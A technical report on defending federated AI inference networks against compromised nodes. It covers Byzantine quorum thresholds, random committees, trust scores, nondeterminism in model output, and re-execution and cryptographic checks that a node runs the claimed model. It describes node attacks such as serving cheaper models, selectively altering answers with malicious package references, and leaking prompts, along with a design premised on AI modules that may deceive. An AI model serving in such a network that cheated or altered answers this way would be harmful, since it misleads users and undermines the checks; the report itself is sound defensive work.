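# Byzantine quorums and trust scores for federated AI nodes

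## Federations of AI nodes and what a compromised node can do

A federation of AI nodes is a set of separately operated machines or services, called nodes, that answer model queries for the same users. A node's operator may be a university, a cloud company or a person with a gaming PC. A coordinator, which can be a company or a program, sends queries to the nodes and combines the replies if more than one node answers. Users see a single chat window or programming interface and seldom learn whose hardware produced the answer.

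Federations spread the cost of running large models and use idle hardware, but nobody controls all the machines. An operator may cheat to save money, and an honest operator may suffer a break-in. Computer scientists call a node compromised, or Byzantine, if it may behave in any way, including selectively sending false information and coordinating with other nodes. Designers have three main defences. They can require a quorum, a fixed number of matching votes, before the coordinator accepts a result. They can keep a trust score for every node, a number that rises and falls with past behaviour and determines the node's weight, its workload or whether it can stay. They can also control who joins.

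### Three kinds of federation

In the most sheltered kind of federation, a group of institutions pools its machines. The Public AI Inference Utility, which gives the public access to models from state-backed laboratories, including Switzerland's Apertus model, appears to be a federation of this kind. According to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), national and industry partners donate the computing clusters, and a load balancer spreads requests over them regardless of country. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* counted 20 clusters in five or more countries for the launch month. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) names some of the hosts, including Amazon's cloud in Zurich, Exoscale in Austria and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. The hosts are identifiable organisations, and the other members know whom to contact when something goes wrong. Scientific computing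 has similar arrangements. *AI4EOSC* (2025) describes a research platform where each provider hosts its own language models and users reach them all through a single access point, while the toolkit in *FIRST* (2025) sends requests to whichever supercomputing cluster has free capacity.

OpenRouter, by contrast, is a broker. It owns the customer relationship and passes each request to an outside company that runs the model. Much of its traffic goes to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and host. In November 2026 Hugging Face, the main public library of such models, replaced its own router with OpenRouter's. *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of hosts at more than 80. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) counts 131 providers in all, up from 78 a year earlier. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*,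 the broker by default chooses among them by measured price, throughput, latency and reliability. A dishonest host could do well on the first three by running a smaller model than the one the customer asked for, because a smaller model is cheaper to run and faster.

The third kind is open to anyone. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market in which the owner of a single graphics card can sign up and earn money by answering queries. An early version, BeeNet, is already running. Participants identify themselves by cryptographic keys, which are free to create, so one person can join under many identities.

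All three services send a request to one host at a time. Public AI's load balancer and OpenRouter's router do not send the same request to several nodes and count the answers, and in Lin and Zhang's system a second machine later re-runs only a small sample of jobs. Voting among nodes is therefore mostly a proposal for these services, and it would multiply their computing costs.

### Serving and training

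Engineers also use "federated" to describe training in which several parties build one model together without pooling their data. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a current case at United States national laboratories, where a central server coordinates training runs on different supercomputers. The model's weights cross the network, but the raw data stays at each site. A compromised participant can corrupt the shared model, which affects everyone who later uses it. In federated inference, or serving, the models are already trained, and a compromised node spoils individual queries as they reach it.

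Researchers disagree on what counts as federated inference. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for systems in which no party sees the user's query, another owner's model or any single model's prediction in readable form. That would exclude Lin and Zhang's market, whose ordinary workers can read the prompts they receive. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more loosely, for any scheme in which a central server queries models that others hold and combines the outputs. The rest of this report uses the looser definition because it fits the services that exist.

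In the threat model of Dhasade and colleagues, up to f of the n participants may return arbitrary outputs on any given query, where f is less than half of n. The server does not know which participants these are, and they may change from one query to the next. The number f is the fault bound, the largest number of compromised nodes that a guarantee allows for. Designers assume this number rather than measure it, and if more nodes are compromised, the guarantee fails without warning.

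In a mixed-model federation, participants run different models, so two honest ones may give different answers. The federation therefore needs an aggregator, a rule that turns several outputs into one result. In a same-model federation, all nodes claim to run the same model, as when several of OpenRouter's hosts offer the same open-weight release. The coordinator can then check outputs against each other, and a discrepancy is stronger evidence of a faulty or compromised node than it would be in a mixed-model federation.

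### What a compromised node can do

The most obvious way for a node to cheat is to answer queries with a cheaper model than it claims to run and keep the difference. Lin and Zhang cite documented cases of deceptive model claims in paid markets. At BeeNet's published prices, an owner earns $0.056 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Lin and Zhang estimate that a home card handling one request at a time uses $0.078 of electricity to produce them, so its owner loses money on honest work. Handling many requests at once lowers the electricity cost to $0.019 or less and makes the work profitable, so the pressure to cheat falls mainly on the operators with the least traffic.

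Other attacks target the user. A node can run the right model and then alter the answer, for instance by adding a reference to a malicious software package to otherwise good code. This is much harder to catch if the node does it only on chosen queries. Suppose a node alters one answer in 10,000, always on a query that mentions a particular company's payroll system, and the coordinator re-runs one query in 100 on a machine it trusts. Such a re-run is an outside check, meaning evidence about correctness that does not come from the nodes' votes. Over a million queries, the node alters 100 answers, which leaves its average accuracy at 99.99 percent, and the coordinator can expect to re-run one of those 100 queries.

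A compromised node can leak prompts without altering its answers, and this has happened on a commercial scale. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos planted bait in two million prompts to AI services and found three breached providers, as well as others that had broken promises not to keep data. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys to an empty Amazon account, so anyone who tried a key revealed which prompt they had read. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the broker had dropped three providers and withdrawn its "zero data retention" label from 125 model listings, some of them only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. A breached provider may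 have no bad intentions, and its answers may still be correct. Comparing them with other providers' answers would not have revealed these leaks.

Or the node can stay silent, which delays the user and, if enough nodes do it together, stops the service.

Some federations also have nodes score other nodes' work. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2026) builds on one such scheme, Proof of Quality, in which one set of nodes produces answers and another set grades them. The grades decide which outputs count as good and who gets paid. A compromised grader can falsely raise its accomplices' scores and lower those of their honest rivals. Because an honest grader may be noisy, a moderately false score looks much like a mistake.

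The remaining job is to keep the shared record of who did which task, with what result and for what pay. The typical abuse is equivocation, which means telling different parties different things about the same matter. A record-keeper might tell one coordinator that node 12 failed a test and another that it passed. It might also omit an inconvenient entry. Lin and Zhang guard against some of this with a public log that operators can add to but not alter, and by having the customer and the worker each keep a signed copy of the job's terms. But they let one operator hold several roles at first, and they state as a precondition that auditors do not collude with workers. If the same person runs the node that answers and the node that grades it, the grade is no evidence that the answer is good.

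### Crashes, lies and the Byzantine generals

Silence is the mildest of these faults. A node with a crash fault stops, but its earlier messages were sound, and a coordinator that hears nothing can turn to another node. A node with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way. It may keep sending plausible messages, and it may look healthy to some observers and broken to others. It can also hide its fault by staying silent, because the coordinator cannot tell a node that refuses to answer from one with a bad connection.

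A federation has to balance safety, which means that the coordinator accepts no wrong result, against liveness, which means that it eventually accepts a right one. A coordinator that rejects everything is safe but useless. Accepting the first reply it receives would keep it live but make it easy to fool. Raising the quorum improves safety but weakens liveness, because compromised nodes can withhold the additional votes that the coordinator must wait for.

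The theory goes back to an aerospace problem. In 1978 Robert Shostak, at the research institute SRI, was working on a NASA-sponsored project to build a reliable computer system out of several machines, and he asked how many machines it takes to reach agreement when some of them are faulty. Shostak, Marshall Pease and Leslie Lamport published the answer in 1980 in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, and in 1982 they retold the problem as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. (The generals were Albanian in the first version; a colleague suggested an army less likely to take offence.)

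Several generals surround a city and must attack together or retreat together. They can communicate only by messenger, and some are traitors. Suppose there are nine generals, of whom four favour attack, four favour retreat, and one is a traitor. The traitor sends a vote for attack to the first four and a vote for retreat to the others. Each camp counts five votes out of nine for its own plan, so the first four attack alone. The traitor has split the army by equivocating, without forging any messages. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" proves that without unforgeable signatures, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of all the generals are traitors.

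In the Byzantine generals problem, the generals need to agree on a plan, and either plan works if they all follow it. A traitor who gives them all the same bad advice does not prevent agreement. Users of a federation also need the agreed answer to be correct. When a user asks about a drug dose, for example, agreement among seven nodes does not help if their answer is wrong.

### From generals to AI models

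deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, carried the idea over to AI. They start from the premise that any single model can fail or deceive, whatever its training, and they conclude that critical decisions should not depend on one. In their design several AI modules receive the same input, and each proposes an answer or an action. To tolerate f faulty modules a builder installs 3f + 1 of them, so four for a single fault. A consensus layer then compares the proposals. It can be a simple vote counter, or a protocol in which one module acts as leader, the others confirm its proposal in rounds of messages, and a new leader takes over if they cannot agree.

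Besides setting up the vote, the builder must isolate the modules so that a faulty one can influence the outcome only through its vote. The modules should also differ in architecture, training data and preferably vendor, because identical copies make identical mistakes. deVadoss and Artzt cite the Space Shuttle, which flew four computers with the same software and a fifth with independently written software as a backup. They warn that if one design flaw can flip more than f modules at once, "the guarantee is void." They also accept that modules with a shared bias may consistently agree on a bad decision.

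They offer an architecture and an argument, but no experiments. They did not build the system, attack it or measure how often different models make the same error, and their argument depends on the rate of these shared errors. Their definition of safety, taken from the Byzantine generals problem, requires that no two sound modules decide differently, but not that the decision be right. In one of their examples, four of a car's five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. The four are correct in the example, but the car would also have driven on if the fifth had been correct.

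The proposal is also harder to apply to a federation. deVadoss and Artzt have in mind the modules of a single AI system, whose builder chooses the modules and isolates them from each other. A federation has no such builder. Operators volunteer, nobody can prevent them from communicating with each other, and one operator may secretly pose as ten.

### A running example

An example federation has 100 nodes, of which 20 are compromised and may collude. The coordinator follows the rules. For each query, it draws a committee of 7 nodes at random and asks them all the same question. On average, 1.4 of the 7 are compromised. The chance that none are compromised is 80/100 × 79/99 × … × 74/94, or about 0.20, so roughly four committees in five contain at least one compromised node.

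If the coordinator sent each query to one random node instead of a committee, a fifth of the queries would land on a compromised node, so the attackers could falsify up to a fifth of the answers and read a fifth of the prompts. The committee is supposed to reduce the share of falsified answers, but it lets the attackers read about 80 percent of the prompts, because they have a member on about four committees in five. If the coordinator required all seven members to agree, the attackers could also block about 80 percent of the queries by staying silent or dissenting.

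Fixing the number of compromised nodes at 20 favours the defence in one respect. In an open network, attackers would try to raise the number by rejoining under new names, and a real coordinator would not know the number to begin with. This makes it appealing to combine three defences. Admission rules are meant to limit the number of compromised nodes, trust scores to reduce the influence of those that misbehave, and a quorum to stop the rest from getting a false answer accepted. The claim to be examined is that this combination limits the harm compromised nodes can cause, whatever they do.

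## Quorums and the one-third, one-half and one-honest-node thresholds

The theoretical literature uses "quorum" both for the required number of matching votes and for the group of nodes that cast them. The size of the quorum, and the number of nodes needed to outvote each compromised one, depend on the task. Engineers most often quote the limit for keeping a shared record, which is that fewer than a third of the nodes may be compromised. A coordinator that only compares answers to a question can tolerate almost half of the nodes being compromised. If anyone can prove that a false answer is false, one honest node is enough.

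In the formulas below, N is the number of nodes that vote, f is the fault bound and q is the quorum.

### Agreeing on a shared record

Suppose the nodes of a federation jointly keep the list of members, and two operators apply for the last free place. Either operator is acceptable, but every honest node must record the same one. Each honest node votes once, for whichever application reached it first, but compromised nodes may vote for both.

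Take any two groups of q nodes. Together they have 2q members, but only N nodes exist, so at least 2q − N nodes belong to both groups. For the record to split, one group must vote for the first applicant and another group for the second, which means that every node in the overlap votes twice. Only compromised nodes do that, and there are at most f of them. An overlap larger than f therefore rules out a split:

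2q − N > f

Compromised nodes can also stay silent, in which case only N − f votes may ever arrive. To keep the record moving, the quorum must not exceed that number:

q ≤ N − f

Putting the largest allowed quorum, N − f, into the first condition gives 2(N − f) − N > f, which simplifies to N > 3f, or N ≥ 3f + 1 in whole numbers.

For f = 4, the smallest possible group has 13 nodes. The first condition then requires at least nine votes and the second allows at most nine, so q = 9. Any two sets of nine nodes share at least five, and at least one of those five is honest. With 12 nodes, the first condition still requires nine votes but the second allows only eight, so no quorum size works.

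If a fifth node of the 13 is compromised, the guarantee no longer holds. The five attackers can vote for the first applicant when they talk to four of the honest nodes, and for the second when they talk to the other four. Each group then counts nine votes, its own four and the attackers' five, and the two groups record different applicants. If the attackers stay silent instead, the remaining eight nodes cannot reach a quorum.

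A group larger than the minimum can allow more than one quorum size. If all 100 nodes of the running example vote and the designer assumes f = 20, any quorum from 61 to 80 satisfies both conditions. A quorum of 67 tolerates the most compromised nodes, 33.

No voting scheme can tolerate one-third or more of its nodes being compromised on a network that may delay messages for an unknown length of time. Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer proved this in 1988, and the research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains the proof with three nodes, A, B and C, of which B is compromised. A starts with the value 1 and C with the value 0. B tells A that it also has 1 and tells C that it also has 0, while the attacker delays all messages between A and C. To A, C appears to have crashed. The protocol must work even if one node is silent, so A eventually has to decide without C, and it records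 1. For the same reason, C decides without A and records 0. Signatures do not help, because B signs both statements and the honest nodes discover the contradiction only after they have decided.

The Byzantine generals need a two-thirds loyal majority only if traitors can lie about what others told them. In another Decentralized Thoughts post (2019), B and C accuse each other without proof, and A cannot decide whom to trust. With unforgeable signatures and messengers who always arrive on time, the loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors, provided they don't have to prove the outcome to an outsider (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021). A federation on the public internet cannot rely on timely messages, and its record is of little use if outsiders cannot check it, so designers generally plan for 3f + 1 nodes.

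The standard protocol for this task is PBFT, which *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) introduced for networks like the internet. One node, the primary, assigns each incoming request a number and sends the proposal to the others. The other nodes then tell everyone which proposal they received. A node proceeds only when it has the primary's proposal and 2f matching messages from the other nodes, which together make a quorum of 2f + 1. It then announces that it is ready to commit, and carries out the request once it has 2f + 1 such announcements, including its own. The first exchange stops a dishonest primary from giving two requests the same number, and the second preserves the decision if the nodes replace the primary partway through. With four nodes and one compromised, each quorum is three.

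PBFT never accepts conflicting entries, however slow the network is, as long as at most f nodes are compromised. Timing affects only liveness, and the protocol makes progress unless delays keep growing indefinitely. Castro and Liskov wanted to prevent an attack on some earlier systems, in which nodes expelled members that seemed to have failed. An attacker could slow down honest nodes until the others expelled them, and then outvote the rest. When Castro and Liskov built a replicated file service on PBFT, it ran only 3 percent slower than an unreplicated one. File operations take little compute to repeat, so this result does not carry over to large models, where repeating the work accounts for most of the overhead.

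Adding nodes can also make agreement faster. *Dugong* (Danezis, Kokoris-Kogias and Sonnino, 2026) compares a family of protocols that several blockchains use. With 3f + 1 nodes, these protocols need three rounds of messages to settle an entry, and with 5f + 1 they can do it in two. For f = 4, that means 21 nodes instead of 13. If nodes may crash but never lie, nine nodes can tolerate four crashes and still settle an entry in two rounds.

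### Comparing answers at a coordinator

A coordinator that asks several nodes the same question has an easier task than keeping a record, because the right answer does not depend on how the nodes vote. We assume for now that the nodes run the same model, that honest nodes given the same prompt return identical text, and that the coordinator itself is honest.

The coordinator can then accept any answer that f + 1 nodes return. At most f of them are compromised, so at least one is honest, and an honest node returns the right answer. Two different answers can never both collect f + 1 votes, because each would need a vote from an honest node. To guarantee f + 1 matching replies even if every compromised node stays silent, the federation needs f + 1 honest nodes, so N must be at least 2f + 1. A committee of seven can therefore have three compromised members and still return the right answer with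 a quorum of four.

This works if the honest replies arrive before the coordinator has to decide. A coordinator with no deadline can wait until f + 1 replies match. One with a deadline may have to settle for the first N − f replies, since the remaining f might never come. If the missing replies all belong to honest nodes with slow connections, the coordinator has replies from all f compromised nodes and only N − 2f honest ones. It needs f + 1 honest replies, so N − 2f ≥ f + 1, which again requires N ≥ 3f + 1. A committee of seven then tolerates two compromised members instead of three. An attacker can delay honest replies by flooding those nodes with traffic, which Castro and Liskov consider generally easier than taking control of a node.

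If the answer to a query depends on earlier queries, for example because one of them changed a stored document, the nodes must process all queries in the same order or their answers will differ. PBFT has the same 3f + 1 nodes order the queries and execute them. In *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003) split these jobs between two groups. 3f + 1 nodes agree on the order and attach a proof of it, and a separate group of 2g + 1 nodes, of which up to g may be compromised, executes the queries. The client accepts a result when g + 1 of the execution nodes return it.

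The split suits federations of AI nodes because ordering takes much less computation than running a large model. Thirteen ordinary servers could keep the record with f = 4, while seven machines with graphics cards answer the queries with g = 3. A query that does not depend on other queries needs no ordering, only the seven answers, but these still take seven times the computation of asking one node.

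Yin and colleagues also addressed leaks, which replication makes worse. They placed a row of filtering machines between the workers and the outside world to let through only answers that enough workers agree on. The workers must have no other connection. A data centre's sole owner can arrange this, but in a federation each operator controls their own node's network connection, and a dishonest one can copy prompts without going through the filter.

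### Reading stored data

A coordinator sometimes needs to retrieve information, such as node 12's latest test result, from servers that may be out of date or dishonest. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, worked out how many servers this takes. In their scheme, a writer sends the new value with a timestamp to one quorum of servers, and a reader later asks another quorum. Some honest servers in the second quorum missed the update and return the old value, so the reader depends on the servers in both quorums.

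If the tester signs the result and its timestamp together, a compromised server cannot forge a newer one. It can only hide the update and return an older signed result. The reader discards anything without a valid signature and takes the most recent remaining value, so one honest, up-to-date server is enough. The two quorums must therefore share at least f + 1 servers, and together with the limit q ≤ N − f this again gives N ≥ 3f + 1.

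Without signatures, a compromised server can make up a result and give it a future date, so the reader must ignore any value that fewer than f + 1 servers report. For the true value to pass this test, the overlap between two quorums must contain at least f + 1 honest servers. Up to f other servers in the overlap may be compromised, so its minimum size, 2q − N, must be at least 2f + 1. Since q ≤ N − f, this requires N ≥ 4f + 1. For f = 4, the federation needs 17 servers and quorums of 13, compared with 13 servers and quorums of nine for signed data.

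Both rules assume that the reader knows f. A reader who takes the most common reply needs more servers, at least 5f (20 when f = 4), because attackers can vote with honest servers that still have the old value. These numbers apply to Malkhi and Reiter's method of reading and writing. Later designs for the same kind of network need f fewer servers for both signed and unsigned data.

Signing every test result takes little computation, so a federation has little reason to run the additional servers that unsigned results would require. The signature shows who issued a result and that nobody has altered it, but it is no evidence that the tester was honest.

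### When one honest node is enough

All the thresholds so far count votes, because the deciding party cannot tell which of two conflicting claims is true. When it can check the claims itself, it needs only one correct reply, however many wrong ones it receives. For example, if a coordinator asks nodes for the factors of a large number, it can multiply the factors in each reply to check whether they are right.

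The same reasoning works if a false answer is hard to recognise but any honest node that examines it can prove the error. The coordinator asks f + 1 nodes. At least one is honest, and if the others agree on a false answer, that node objects and supplies the proof. The coordinator does not need to know which node is honest or how many others disagree with it. A compromised node can object to a correct answer, but its proof will fail, and the coordinator will lose only the time spent checking it.

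If one honest node is enough to block a false answer, tolerating f compromised nodes takes f + 1 nodes instead of 2f + 1, or four instead of seven when f is 3. The honest node must examine the answer, and its objection must arrive before the coordinator acts, so an attacker who can delay the objection can defeat the scheme. The node must also be able to prove that the answer is false, which is itself a problem for language model output.

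### Hardware that prevents equivocation

Keeping a shared record takes 3f + 1 nodes because compromised nodes can vote twice. If they cannot, two quorums need only one node in common, honest or not, since that node can vote only once. The first condition becomes 2q − N ≥ 1. Combined with q ≤ N − f, this gives N ≥ 2f + 1. For f = 4, nine nodes with a quorum of five are enough, instead of 13 with a quorum of nine.

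*Fides* (Xie, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol built on this principle. Each node has a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that runs a small program its owner cannot alter. The program keeps a counter that only goes up and binds every outgoing message to a new counter value. A node that sent opposite votes to different nodes would have to use the same value twice, which the hardware does not allow.

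The smaller overlap created a liveness problem. In Fides, nodes proceed in rounds, and each message refers to messages from the round before. Related protocols require 2f + 1 of these references, but Fides requires only f + 1, so in the worst case the references from two rounds have only one honest node in common. An attacker who controls message timing can delay that node's messages indefinitely. The record stays consistent because no node has equivocated, but the nodes never reach a decision. Xie and colleagues proved that the protocol can make progress if it decides over groups of at least three rounds. They chose four because with three the wait could grow in proportion to f.

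The benefit also depends on the counter keeping its value through a restart. If the hardware has no permanent memory of its own, an attacker can restart it from an old saved state. The counter then returns to an earlier value, which the node can use again for a different message. Decentralized Thoughts (2023) shows that such an attack restores the full one-third bound on networks with unpredictable delays.

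A counter makes a node send everyone the same message, which matters for a shared record, but the message can still be false. When a coordinator compares answers, the worst case was already that all f compromised nodes return the same false answer, so the coordinator still needs 2f + 1 nodes.

### Committees drawn at random

In the running example, the 20 compromised nodes are well under a third of the federation, but they may make up a larger share of a committee of seven. If the coordinator accepts any answer that four of the seven return, attackers with at least four seats can make it accept a false answer.

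The chance of this follows from counting committees. Let C(a, b) stand for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(100, 7) possible committees, and C(20, 4) × C(80, 3) of them have exactly four compromised members. Adding the committees with five, six and seven gives

P(at least 4) = [C(20, 4)·C(80, 3) + C(20, 5)·C(80, 2) + C(20, 6)·C(80, 1) + C(20, 7)] / C(100, 7)

= (398,065,200 + 48,992,640 + 3,100,800 + 77,520) / 16,007,560,800

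≈ 0.028

The attackers therefore control about 2.8 percent of committees. Over a million queries, they can falsify about 28,000 answers, compared with 200,000 if each query went to a single random node. Using committees cuts that number by a factor of about seven but takes seven times as much computation.

The following table quantifies the trade-off between safety and liveness for a committee of seven, assuming that all honest replies arrive in time.

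| Votes required out of 7 | Committees that can return a false answer | Committees that attackers can block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.33% | 14.1% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 42.6% |
| 7 | 0.0005% | 80.2% |

The last row also applies when one honest node is enough. If any honest member can prove that an answer is false, the attackers need all seven seats to get a false answer accepted, and they hold all seven on about one committee in 206,000. They also lose the power to block, provided the honest members answer in time, because dissent without a proof no longer counts.

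A deadline, by contrast, reduces the number of compromised members a committee can tolerate. If the coordinator of a seven-member committee decides after five replies, the committee is safe against two compromised members but not three. Because 14.1 percent of committees have at least three, allowing for slow replies makes the share of committees without a guarantee five times as large.

Larger committees help, but how much depends on the share of compromised nodes in the whole federation. The next table shows the chance that a majority of the committee is compromised.

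| Committee size | 20 of 100 nodes compromised | 40 of 100 nodes compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 35.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 31.4% |
| 7 | 2.8% | 28.4% |
| 13 | 0.37% | 21.4% |
| 21 | 0.015% | 14.6% |

With 20 compromised nodes, enlarging the committee from seven members to 21 triples the work and makes a compromised majority almost 190 times rarer. With 40 compromised nodes, the same increase only halves the risk. If more than half of the federation is compromised, larger committees increase the risk, because a larger sample is more likely to reflect the compromised majority. Limiting the number of compromised nodes through the admission rules is therefore more valuable than enlarging the committee.

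Random committees are poorly suited to keeping the shared record. A committee of 13 drawn from the running example has five or more compromised members 8.4 percent of the time, and five are enough to split its record. A split record can affect every later decision that relies on it, whereas a false answer harms one user. The full federation of 100 avoids this problem with a quorum of 67, and because votes on the record are short messages, it is practical for every node to vote.

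These percentages apply when the coordinator draws the committee fairly from a list of 100 separate operators and the attackers cannot choose which nodes to compromise after seeing the draw.

### What the theorems assume

These results all assume the fault bound holds, which Yin and colleagues count among their design's strong assumptions. If a federation weights votes by trust, the inequalities apply to the attackers' share of the total weight instead of their number, and that share is no easier to know than the number.

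Counting nodes one by one also makes sense only if they fail separately. Castro and Liskov assume independent failures and explain that justifying this assumption would take different software implementations, operating systems, administrators and root passwords. Malkhi and Reiter allow the designer to name groups of servers that may fail together. If any one group may be compromised at a time, their scheme needs at least four groups for signed data and five for unsigned data, no matter how many servers each group contains. By this standard, a federation whose 100 nodes all rent machines from the same three cloud companies has too few groups to keep even signed data safe if one of those companies is compromised.

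The nodes outside the compromised minority must also do their job correctly. For a bank ledger, this means running a program that adds and subtracts without mistakes. An AI node, however, can follow every rule of the protocol and still give a wrong answer. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, prove that counting votes cannot rule this out, however large the quorum. They compare two situations in which the nodes send exactly the same votes, but the approved action is right in one and wrong in the other. A rule based only on the votes must treat the two alike, so a guarantee of correctness has to rest on something else, such as an outside check or a limit on how often honest nodes make the same mistake.

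Finally, the coordinator has to recognise when two answers mean the same thing. *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić, 2016) points out that standard replication requires a deterministic application, one that always produces the same output from the same input and starting state. Language models often choose their words partly at random. Seven honest nodes may recommend the same drug dose in seven different sentences, and a coordinator that compares text will find no matching votes among them. If three compromised nodes send identical false sentences, theirs is the most common reply. A quorum of four would still reject it, but the user would get no answer.

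Even when all these assumptions hold, the protocol itself may contain a mistake. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent rewrote published protocols in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The agent found four previously unreported flaws in two systems, EPaxos Revisited and Bodega, both of which are designed to tolerate nodes that crash but not nodes that lie. Because of one flaw in Bodega, one reader can see a new value and the next can be told that no value exists.

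Danezis and colleagues found similar problems in protocols designed for Byzantine faults. Two of these, Black Marlin and S-Minnow, have one rule for settling an entry immediately and another for settling it later. If a compromised leader sends two versions of its message, the two rules can pick different versions. Both protocols can fail this way with four nodes, one of them compromised, which is exactly the case the 3f + 1 condition is supposed to cover. The quorums were large enough, but the later rule did not check whether a quorum had supported the version it picked. Danezis and colleagues give computer-checked proofs for their own protocol in about 125,000 lines of Lean code. The proofs cover the protocol's specification and a version written in Lean, but are not yet formally linked to the separate Rust program the researchers wrote for practical use.

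## Checking whether a node runs the model it claims

In a same-model federation, a quorum counts matching answers, but honest nodes may word theirs differently, so the coordinator cannot simply compare the text. Engineers can either make honest nodes produce identical output or measure how far a node's output differs from what the claimed model would produce.

### Why honest nodes return different text

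A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

Honest nodes running the same model often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as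 "New York City", both correct. If a coordinator drew seven of these answers at random and required four to be identical, the quorum would fail more than 98 percent of the time, even though no node had cheated.

The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts, and how it splits them depends on the batch size, the number of requests it handles together. Batch size changes with the server's load, which users cannot see. These tiny errors can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal logits, and every later token depends on that choice.

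Separate nodes can differ in hardware and software as well as load. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports bit-identical results whenever the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size were all the same. The only exceptions were certain routines for compressed models, in which parallel processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. When the set-ups differed, the number format had the largest effect, followed by the software for the model's attention layers and the GPU type, while batch size mattered less. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a small early difference can change the chain of thought and the final answer in models that reason at length before answering.

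Above temperature zero, the software also uses random numbers. Two nodes draw the same ones only if they start from the same seed and use the same sampling routine.

### Exact re-execution and disputes

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new routines raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar option for SGLang, a widely used serving program. These routines give consistent results on one kind of machine, but a different GPU may still round differently.

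*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a project of the company Gensyn, addresses differences between GPUs with RepOps, a software library that performs additions in the same order on every GPU. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, RepOps slowed inference by 58 percent for a Llama model with one billion parameters and by 98 percent for one with eight billion. On the older T4, it slowed the smaller model by 218 percent. RepOps handles only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per node, which rules out most large models as hosts now serve them.

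Once honest nodes agree exactly, the coordinator can send a query to two of them and accept the answer if they match. If they differ, Verde finds out which one is wrong without running the whole model again. Each node treats its run as a sequence of operators, such as single matrix multiplications. For every operator it computes hashes of the inputs and outputs, short codes that change if the data changes. A referee, which can be the coordinator itself, compares the two lists and finds the first operator where they differ. What it does next depends on the disagreement:

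- If the nodes disagree about which operator belongs there, the referee looks it up in the model's published structure.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the model's weights or to an earlier output that both nodes had accepted.
- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee recomputes that operator.

Recomputing one operator takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. Because the comparison is exact, an honest node cannot lose a dispute, and one honest node is enough to defeat a false answer. A cheating node escapes detection only if every other node on the query colludes with it or makes the same error. In the running example, compromised nodes hold a majority on 10.1 percent of three-member committees but all three seats on only 0.7 percent.

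Cankaya proposes that nodes keep using the fast standard software and record their set-up and batch size, which adds one number for each pass through the model. A checker can then reproduce the rounding exactly. It does not need the same GPU, because Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts the output of several NVIDIA GPU types bit for bit, and tested it on a full pass through a four-billion-parameter model. Another option is to compute with whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) shows that honest machines then agree, but leaves the protocol for catching dishonest ones to later work.

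### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A node can prove cryptographically that a specific model produced its answer. Anyone can check the proof without re-running the model, so the coordinator does not need a second node. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues put the overhead at more than 10,000 times the computation itself. It has since fallen sharply, to a factor of 41 to 50 in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). There, proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. The proof applies to a whole-number version of the model, whose most likely next token differs from the original's at 13.7 percent of positions. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a much larger model, but its default proof covers only one output token. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic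 Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less work but gives a weaker guarantee. The node commits to a full record of its computation and reveals only a few randomly chosen parts.

### Fingerprints of internal activations

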